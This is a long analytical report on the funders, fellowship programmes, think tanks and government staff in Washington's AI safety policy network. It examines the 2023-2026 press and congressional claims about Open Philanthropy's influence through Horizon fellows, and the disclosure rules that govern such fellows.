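# Mapping the network of AI safety funders, fellowships, think tanks and government staff

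## What a network map of AI safety staff covers

AI safety policy aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because someone misuses a system (to design a weapon, for example) or because the system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot correct. Measures under discussion in Washington include safety tests before a company releases a model and limits on the export of advanced chips. Some people who work on these questions came to them through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Many effective altruists consider AI one of the gravest risks to humanity.

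A policy network consists of the organisations and people concerned with one policy question, and the ties among them. For AI safety in Washington, the organisations are funders, think tanks, fellowship programmes, AI companies, congressional offices and federal agencies. A network map of AI safety staff records who pays, trains and employs their staff.

### Nodes, ties, access and influence

Each person or organisation on the map is a node, and each recorded relation between two of them is a tie. For example, TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, which lists the technologists the nonprofit placed on Capitol Hill in 2026, includes Alexander Koch, a fellow who works on export controls and semiconductors for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A fellow works in a government office or think tank for a fixed term, usually with pay from an outside programme. Koch's placement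 gives the map three nodes (TechCongress, Koch and the committee) and two ties (a stipend and a placement). Rahul Hebbar, a fellow from the 2025 class, has since taken a full-time job with the same committee, also on export controls, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). TechCongress is therefore connected to the committee's work on export controls through two people. Their shared employer isn't enough evidence to draw a tie between Koch and Hebbar, because the majority and the minority on a committee hire separate staffs.

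The revolving door is the movement of people between government jobs and the organisations that government decisions affect. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* estimates that about a third of its fellows go back to industry afterwards, in more policy-oriented jobs. People also move from industry into government. Some fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that runs a similar programme, came straight from large AI companies. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interviewer asked Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot whether this gave those companies undue influence. He replied that some former employees are quite critical of what they saw there. That is plausible, and it is a problem for the map-maker, because a tie that records only that someone used to work at OpenAI doesn't show whether they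 support or criticise the company.

Access means being able to reach decision-makers, while influence means changing what they would otherwise have decided. In April 2024 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, submitted written testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee supporting new funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress shut in 1995. As a sitting member of the House, he had about as much access as anyone could, but the office is still closed. Takano (2024) also described a more likely example of influence. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration recommended that Congress strengthen its existing research services and create a new advisory office. House appropriators then raised funding for the existing services, but Congress did not create the office. The increase counts as the Academy's influence only if the appropriators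 would not have voted for it anyway, which is hard to find out.

Journalists often describe access as influence. For example, the Washington Examiner ran the headline *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, but the article opens with facts about access, namely that the nonprofit placed fellows who at times worked on policy that effective altruists care about.

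### A method or a figure of speech

Political scientists used network imagery long before anyone measured much. They wrote of "iron triangles", each made up of a federal agency, a congressional subcommittee and an interest group, and in 1978 Hugh Heclo proposed the looser "issue network" instead. The American sociologists Laumann and Knoke did much to turn this imagery into a method. In *The organizational state* (1987), they studied US energy and health policy between 1977 and 1981, and sought to explain relations between organisations more than those between individual politicians or voters.

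By the mid-1990s network vocabulary was widespread, and Dowding (1995), in *Model or Metaphor?*, complained that most of it was metaphor. In a model, the structure of the network explains the outcome. If the members and their resources stay the same but the ties between them change, the model predicts a different outcome. The studies Dowding reviewed instead explained outcomes by the members' legal authority, knowledge, reputation and power to reward or punish, and researchers added the label "network" afterwards. He likewise argued that reporting the breakdown of a tight community and its replacement by a looser network describes a change without explaining it.

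In one of Dowding's cases, a local drainage committee on the south-east coast of England, whose members had all suffered in the floods of 1953, wanted the most comprehensive sea defences. The agriculture ministry, which helped to pay for such schemes, preferred cheaper ones. Both sides had professional experts willing to defend their plans, so Dowding judged knowledge the least important resource in the dispute. The committee relied on its legal right to proceed and had to find much of the money itself. If Congress works the same way, a programme that supplies it with experts does not by itself give anyone influence.

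Dowding did accept the mathematical network analysis of sociology as a real model, though he expected little from it. Pappi and Henning (1998) were more hopeful. In *Policy Networks*, they proposed identifying specific types of relation and using the characteristics of the resulting network to predict policy outcomes. Two decades after Dowding's article, Oliver and Acuto (2015) still found scholars treating policy networks as a way of governing, as a metaphor or as actual configurations of people and organisations. By Pappi and Henning's standard, a chart with one large funder in the middle remains a metaphor until someone uses the funder's position, usually measured by a centrality score, to predict a decision and then checks the prediction.

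### The organisations on the map

The large funder in such charts is usually Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It says in a press release that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

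Open Philanthropy incubated the Horizon fellowship and provided almost $3 million for its 2022 class, before Horizon became a separate nonprofit. Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Zwetsloot had helped launch. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, where Zwetsloot later worked for a few months as a contractor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which reported all of this, also named two other Horizon donors, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot told the interviewer that he had run the project independently from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

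TechCongress places its fellows only in Congress. Travis Moore founded it in 2015 because he had needed it himself as a congressional staffer, he said in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*. The programme is small. TechCongress (2026) reported 16 fellows arriving in January, but its later list of placements has 15 names. Anyone building a dataset has to settle such mismatches by hand. The two programmes also mix socially, and fellows from both attended the January launch event on Capitol Hill.

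The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a much larger programme since 1973. Its 2025–26 class has 148 fellows, of whom 102 serve in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Only six of the congressional fellows belong to a special AI cohort. The programme has more than 4,000 alumni across the sciences, so a map that included every AAAS fellow would consist mostly of people with no connection to AI safety.

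The map also includes two think tanks. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the Department of Defense, and it has hosted Horizon fellows. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), based in Washington, focuses on national security and publishes on AI and chip export controls.

### Why Congress takes experts it does not pay

The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress in-house technical advice for more than twenty years, until Congress cut off its funding in 1995, according to *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*, from the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office have since taken over part of the work. By Takano's summary, the National Academy's 2019 review still found gaps in networking, consultation, short- and medium-term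 reports, and scanning for future developments. A fellow working in a congressional office can do much of this missing work.

Members have little room to hire such people themselves. A member of the House pays for the Washington and district offices from one annual allowance and may employ at most 18 permanent staff, so nearly every staffer is a generalist. When Dhruv Kathuria, another 2025 fellow, joined the staff of Representative Jan Schakowsky, the job covered labour and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications and emerging technologies. Technologists also have better offers. Less than 1% of people who finish a PhD in AI go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which attributes the shortage to lower pay and a slow hiring process that is hard to navigate. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors,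 so it had a reason to stress the shortage, but few people on either side of the argument over fellowships dispute that one exists.

The obvious alternative is to revive the old Office of Technology Assessment, which members of both parties keep proposing. Representative Mark Takano and three colleagues introduced a bill in September 2019 (Office of Representative Mark Takano, 2019). A February 2022 version, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, died in committee (LegiScan, 2022). The newest bill, H.R. 10946, dates from the last week of October 2026. Takano leads it again, and the California Republican Jay Obernolte is among the co-sponsors. It would set up a Congressional Office of Technology that had to answer members' questions within two weeks and coordinate with the two existing services to avoid repeating their work. In *Another bipartisan push to reboot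 Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, Will (2026) noted that the bill came with about two months left on the congressional calendar and specified no funding; the most recent request was for $6 million.

If it passed, the new office could still draw staff from scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year at a time, and each would have a tie to an outside employer.

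### How a fellowship runs

Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Applicants had until August 30, 2026 to choose one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tank) and answer written questions. Interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test follow, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Horizon does not require prior policy experience.

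Training runs from January to March, remotely and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs. Rutgers University gives the length as ten weeks in its notice of the programme. Fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they look for a host office. Fellows decide where to apply, Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and the hosts decide whom to take. Nearly all fellows find a match, and most receive several offers.

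Fellows start work in the spring or summer. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks and serve six months, while the rest serve twelve. A second term is possible. Horizon pays the salary, and the host directs and supervises the work. Critical press reports in 2023 focused on this arrangement.

Horizon has raised the base salary for most fellows from $105,000 in 2023 to $130,000 for 2027, and for junior fellows from $70,000 to $78,000. A new senior level, typically for people with at least 12 years of experience, starts at $190,000. Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never take a government salary afterwards. The senior level will test whether Horizon can avoid that. TechCongress pays a good deal less. Its *Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists the equivalent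 of $78,000 a year for early-career fellows, and its *Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists $96,750 for senior fellows.

These fellowships involve few people. Horizon's 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, its largest up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), and its community includes more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to its 2027 call. Horizon also runs a faster AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced professionals into executive branch offices. This is easy to confuse with the AI Rapid Response Cohort, which is AAAS's name for its six AI fellows in Congress.

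TechCongress fellows, by contrast, move to Washington before they have found an office to work in. They spend three weeks on orientation, including visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies, and the next three weeks looking for an office. Early-career fellows stay about 11 months and senior fellows up to 13. They read bills, meet stakeholders, advise staff, accompany members to committee hearings and floor votes, and sometimes help to organise hearings or write oversight letters. TechCongress tells applicants that a fellow rarely gets legislation passed, and it judges success more by what fellows learn.

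The share of fellows who go on to policy jobs depends on which jobs are counted. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, but a think tank job can count as a policy role. At the end of 2025, TechCongress counted 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27%, as full-time congressional staff. Its broader estimate is that a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and a third return to industry in policy-oriented roles. Under a definition as broad as Horizon's, nearly all of them could count.

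## Turning the 2023 press reports into claims that can be tested

On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Later accusations against the fellowships, including a senator's, mostly build on this article and tend to go beyond the facts in it.

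### What Bordelon found

Senators Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico), Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) and Todd Young (Republican, Indiana) were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) also had one, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Bordelon also found current and former fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, RAND and CSET.

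For two of the six congressional placements that Bordelon named, the hosts said the fellow worked mainly on something other than AI rules. Senator Young's fellow worked on biosecurity, and Young's spokesperson said the fellow had little to do with AI policy and mostly helped with the senator's work on a national commission on biotechnology. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, by then a permanent employee, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions.

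Open Philanthropy's initial grant of nearly $3 million for the fellows was small compared with its grants to think tanks. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny had been the founding director of CSET, which received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CNAS had several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of researcher Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million in all on preventing harm from future AI, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, so the initial fellowship grant was less than 1% of that total.

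Bordelon also listed ties between the funder's circle and two leading AI companies:

| Kind of tie | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. | Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in 2021. |
| Board seats | Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana. | Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance, sat on its board. |
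| Personal | None reported | Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and a former roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. |

In September 2023, Matheny himself joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that the role had gone through a conflict-of-interest review and that Matheny had no financial stake.

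These ties are real, but they reach congressional offices mostly through intermediaries. A fellow in Heinrich's office was four ties away from Anthropic, through Horizon, Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz. Of the congressional fellows Bordelon described, only the one in Blumenthal's office had a direct tie to either company.

### The charges and the replies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that the network's interest in speculative dangers would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, agreed and called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". Hiday answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and AI's other effects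 at the same time. That may well be true, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about Congress, which he expected to take up AI once and then stop paying attention.

The think tanks also defended their independence. Hiday said RAND's guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. Tessa Baker of CSET acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, but said CSET alone decides what to study and recommend, and that some of its researchers emphasise present harms. A CNAS spokesperson said the think tank takes no institutional positions. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said many of its grantees on AI policy don't share its concern about catastrophe.

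Critics saw money at stake in licensing. Raji argued that it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could meet its requirements. Levine replied that rules on the most advanced models would burden those companies, but not start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems. He also said that the OpenAI grant was not an equity investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. The companies were split on licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted in June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

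Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He said they also should not draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. He described the fellows as staffers whom the AI industry had inserted into Congress. That overstates their ties, since all but the one from OpenAI were connected to the industry only through a donor. Zwetsloot replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals or steer fellows to particular offices.

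Most of the host offices stressed that the fellows were not in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decides policy and that his fellow always works under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Blumenthal's spokesperson said that the senator makes his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. Rounds's office did not respond. Supervision limits fellows' influence less than the offices implied, because junior staff who answer to a chief of staff still write the first drafts and decide which experts to call. There is also some evidence that fellows had access, since photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show those from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices in the room, though not what either of them did there.

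David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought using Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the money came from. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation supposedly at arm's length. Levine said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy while they set up their own legal entity, and that even then Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said Horizon was now independent, but he did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant.

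Both organisations denied screening applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Bordelon found a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-run effects of technology. Open Philanthropy added that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share any particular worldview. By October 2023 the wording was absent from Horizon's fellowship page.

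Neither side disputed the shortage of technical staff. Zwetsloot said that offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. That hasn't happened, and on November 19, 2026 the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) still asked congressional leaders to restart the Office of Technology Assessment.

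### How the story grew

Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter piece, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that its fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Bordelon's headline described the network as taking over Washington, but his article was more careful. He wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills" and attributed the charge of concealment to the people he interviewed.

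In December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to object that it was planning grants for AI safety research without having announced a competitive process. They also warned that outside groups' research on AI safety often came without evidence. Politico linked the letter to RAND, a possible grant recipient, in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. RAND's funding had already drawn attention because of its work on President Biden's executive order on AI.

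At the end of the month, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described the wider culture clash between effective altruists and the rest of Washington. (Politico had also run an article that month on AI fellows from AAAS.) More than half a dozen sceptical researchers in AI and biosecurity said that staff paid with effective altruist money were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. One said that lawmakers hear about extinction so often that they stop asking whether the risk exists. Some of the researchers would speak only anonymously because groups linked to effective altruism funded their work. Their anonymity suggests that the funders mattered a good deal to researchers, but makes their accounts hard to check.

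Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said on the record that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre's spokesperson replied that its work on large biological threats long predated the first such grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had never funded it to work on existential risks. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that its interest in catastrophes did not mean it dismissed other research, and that critics had also called its work on pandemics speculative until COVID. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who sympathises with the movement, told Politico that its members sincerely believe what they say. He thought the campaign about present harms had been manufactured instead,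 with billions of dollars behind it.

#### The Cruz letters

In July 2024, Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the matter with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. He asked about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities, nonprofits and some other organisations lend employees to federal agencies while continuing to pay them.

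Cruz explained his reasoning in the July 1 letter to the FTC, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Biden's executive order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. In April 2024 the White House announced that they had met every 180-day deadline, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. He conceded that agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees more to do, so the low hiring figure doesn't show that anyone borrowed staff. Citing Bordelon and a later New York Post report, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government.

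This version leaves out Horizon and Open Philanthropy. It reduces a path of several ties to a single tie between a billionaire and government staff, and it treats the billionaire as a representative of an industry. The committee put that reading in the title of its press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The reading fits Moskovitz badly because, although he co-founded Facebook, its parent company, Meta, was resisting effective altruists' efforts to slow AI down by the end of 2023.

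Cruz's questions were better than his conclusion. He asked the FTC to list everyone working there under the Act or a similar programme, with each person's title, office, duties and written agreement, and to say how many employees it had hired or reassigned for AI work. With such answers from all four agencies, a researcher could map this part of the network with little guesswork. The answers were due by July 15, but none of the agencies seems to have published one. Cruz noted that the FTC had failed to answer an earlier approach from his staff. The government may not have had the information readily available. Axios' *Scoop* noted that the Government Accountability Office had found in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management lacked complete and accurate data on these assignments. Axios expected that the letters could lead to a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate. They won,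 but no such investigation seems to have followed.

*Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (Capeloto, 2024) dates Cruz's letter to the Justice Department to November 21, 2024. The letter concerned a different organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. Cruz argued that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires registration by people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal. In the extracts that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he pointed out that the Centre's leaders are based in Britain and its American branch has only a virtual office. Its staff had lobbied in Washington and spoken at a Senate forum, and it was hosting a conference with the British government's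 AI Safety Institute. NIST had cited its work in draft guidance on misuse. These points show that a foreign organisation had good access. They are weaker evidence that a foreign government directed or largely paid for the work, which matters more for registration. Cruz's argument did not involve fellows.

#### From the Examiner to Gooden

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner investigated Horizon and counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also found placements in the White House, federal departments and think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation, and reported some of the funding that Bordelon had asked about. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the initial grant, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given millions more. The community foundation passes on money from wealthy individuals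 in technology, so a map of its grants may not identify the original donors.

According to profiles Horizon had published, one fellow supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. The office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, did not say whether its fellow had helped with his chip export bill, the GAIN AI Act. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions, and told the Examiner that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that host organisations alone decide what fellows do. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and the Examiner noted that some had published essays against heavy regulation. The Examiner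 reused Stretton's 2023 quotation for the conflict-of-interest charge, so a count of critics across the coverage should include him only once.

In April 2026 the same newspaper obtained records of Benjamin Buchanan's appointment to the Biden White House. Matheny, who was working there, brought him in from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, even though Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money at the time. A map that inferred who paid him from CSET's funding would get this wrong. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

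Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, and five colleagues asked the Justice Department on July 21, 2026 to investigate foreign influence on AI policy. Their letter, released by Rep. Lance Gooden's office (2026), is about China and doesn't mention Horizon, its funder or any fellows. The signatories complained of state media attacking American data centres and export controls, and of left-wing nonprofits connected with Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China. They were suspicious of opposition to export controls, whereas the Examiner had treated support for the controls as the sign of outside influence. Senator Tom Cotton had made a similar request about data centres in June, in *Cotton to DOJ* (2026). Gooden had also introduced a disclosure bill in 2025, described in *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*. It would make think tanks and nonprofits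 reveal large contributions from foreign governments and political parties, but not grants from American foundations.

By September 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe these attacks as a way to discredit concerns about AI before they lead to legislation. The attacks targeted the movement's ideas and don't seem to have led to any inquiry into the fellowships.

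### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Three years of coverage contain five separate claims, which support one another less than they seem to:

1. Ties exist between Open Philanthropy, the fellows, the think tanks and leading AI companies. (Documented, with gaps.)
2. Those involved hid the ties. (Partly documented.)
3. The programme chose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. (Inferred, mainly from one document.)
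4. The fellows and think tanks shifted Washington's attention from present harms to catastrophic risk. (Inferred.)
5. The result favoured the leading AI companies. (Inferred.)

Horizon's own website and the spokespeople's answers confirm most of the ties Bordelon reported. To turn these ties into data, a researcher needs a source, a start date and an end date for each one, and, where money changed hands, the amount and the name of whoever ultimately paid. Bordelon did not publish a full list of fellows, so nobody can reproduce his count of "more than a dozen" from the article alone. The researcher also needs to check the subject of each fellow's work with the host office. Otherwise, Young's biosecurity fellow would be recorded as an AI adviser. Stretton's objection depends on little more than the existence of these ties, because he sees a conflict whenever a fellow works on a question in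 which the funder has an interest, whether or not any decision changed.

**Concealment.** Much of the information about these ties was public. Bordelon learned of the OpenAI employee in Blumenthal's office from a biography on Horizon's website, and Open Philanthropy stated on its own website that fellows would help draft legislation. But neither organisation would tell him how much of Horizon's later money came from Open Philanthropy, and the title "Horizon fellow" doesn't indicate who pays. A test of concealment therefore has to establish who knew what, and when. Useful evidence would include dated copies of the web pages, the forms that fellows and offices filed, and records of what Horizon told hosts before they accepted fellows. The government's database of borrowed staff is incomplete, which makes ties hard to find but doesn't show that anyone in this network meant to hide them. The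 email in which a RAND researcher asked recipients to keep a draft licensing proposal off the public internet doesn't show this either. He was keeping a document private, and RAND said he did so because it was unfinished.

**Selection for beliefs.** The August 2022 document is the best evidence in the coverage. It shows that Open Philanthropy wanted applicants who shared its interests to feel welcome, at a time when it was still paying for the programme directly, but it doesn't show that they had a better chance than anyone else. To test that, a researcher would need the scoring criteria and the views of both successful and rejected applicants, measured before the decision. Surveying only the fellows would not be enough. If most of them worried about catastrophe, the cause could be that worried people apply more often, which is homophily and needs no screening. The Examiner's count of Republican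 and Democratic offices doesn't help either, since it describes the hosts.

On whether the network set the agenda, the reporting relies mostly on the impressions of people who work in the field. Some details suggest that it did. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat active on AI, told Politico in 2023 that very few people came to him asking for rules on biased facial recognition, while advocates did press him on extreme risks. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that testimony from a RAND researcher and others had underscored his fear of AI. But *DC vs. Silicon Valley* also contains evidence against this. Senator Cory Booker, Representative Valerie Foushee and Vice President Kamala Harris all objected to the emphasis on extinction. Rounds, who had a Horizon fellow, spoke of lying awake over AI-designed biological weapons but still refused to slow American companies significantly. The economist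 Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, had heard that the movement was having trouble getting through. A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, suggests that if the network did set the agenda in 2023, it didn't do so for long. The article reported that, after a campaign led by IBM and Meta, Lieu was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced AI.

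A test would first measure attention, for example as the share of each office's hearings, bills and public letters devoted to each kind of risk, before and after a fellow arrived. It would then compare those offices with similar ones that had no fellow, because ChatGPT's release had Congress talking about AI anyway. It would also have to check whether attention to catastrophe came at the expense of bias and privacy, or whether both grew together. Cruz's letter shows the risk of relying on critics' impressions. He too complained of outside money behind government AI staff, but one of his examples was former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose associates in the White House science office had, he said, served an agenda on algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination is one of the present harms that Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared the fellows would crowd out.

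The claim that the network benefits companies needs the most evidence, because testing it first requires a policy decision. Congress has not enacted the Blumenthal and Hawley licensing plan, so in 2023 Raji and Levine were both predicting the effects of a rule that did not exist. For a rule that does exist, a researcher can work out which companies fall under it, what compliance costs them, and whether smaller rivals lost ground, and then ask whether the rule would have looked the same without the network. Much of the published argument concerns motive. Moskovitz's promise about his returns and his 2025 transfer of an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million to his charity bear on whether he hoped to profit, but not on whether Anthropic benefited, since a rule can help a company whatever its supporters intended.

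"Leading AI companies" is also too broad a category to test. OpenAI's chief executive wanted licensing, an Anthropic co-founder opposed it, and Meta and IBM campaigned for open-source AI, which some of the proposed rules would have restricted. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* raised a possibility that the press had mostly missed, citing the activist Holly Elmore. She had written that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development because doing so could reduce their influence. If she is right, the companies may have gained most from decisions not to fund these campaigns, which a map of recorded grants would not show.

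## Finding the records: the rules on fellows and what they disclose

Five of the six congressional placements that Bordelon named were in the Senate. Senate rules require a public report on any fellow whose pay comes from outside the government, so there should be a form for each of the five stating who paid the fellow and how much. The sixth fellow worked for the House Science Committee, and the House requires no such report. Federal agencies borrow outside staff under written agreements, which they keep in their own files. A researcher therefore needs to know where a fellow was placed before looking for the records.

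### The House: a rule on duties and no disclosure

House rules forbid "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget. In 1977 a House ethics committee decided that the ban also covered free labour, which it considered no different from money. It exempted internships and fellowships that mainly serve the participant's education and don't give special interests an undue advantage. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) still relies on that decision, and says that an organisation outside Congress should run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose their fellows, but may not raise money for a programme that places people in their own offices.

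The manual defines a fellow as someone on a mid-career education programme whose employer sponsors them and keeps paying their usual salary. That fits an engineer on loan from a company better than a Horizon fellow, who goes on Horizon's payroll for the placement. The manual's definition of an intern may fit a Horizon fellow better, because it allows for pay from a sponsoring body. The same limits apply to fellows and interns, so the label makes little practical difference.

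The main limit is that an office should not give a fellow work that brings "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, or to anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge. In the manual's example, a scientist at a pharmaceutical company offers to spend a year with the Science Committee while the company keeps paying her salary. The committee may accept if she doesn't work on legislation that will "directly benefit" the company. She could presumably work on a space bill, but not on one that extended the company's patents. A bill to increase funding for basic medical research is a less clear case. It might help every drug company a little, and the rule seems to forbid even indirect benefit, but the example rules out only direct benefit.

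The test is even harder to apply to a nonprofit that has policy aims and sells nothing. Such a sponsor gains little money from most bills, so its fellows can work on almost anything if "benefit" means money. But if "benefit" includes getting a policy the sponsor wants, a group that campaigns for chip export controls could not pay a fellow to work on them.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) read a similar Senate rule more broadly in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. One of its cases was Robert Bartolo, a fellow in Senator Bob Casey's office in 2014–15. IEEE-USA, an engineering association, sponsored him, and he worked on a clean-vehicle bill that resembled the association's published recommendations. POGO saw an apparent conflict of interest, although IEEE-USA is not a company with a product to sell. But offices want fellows for their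 expertise, and sponsors usually have views on the subjects their fellows know best, so applying this reading strictly would probably keep a psychology association's fellow away from mental health policy.

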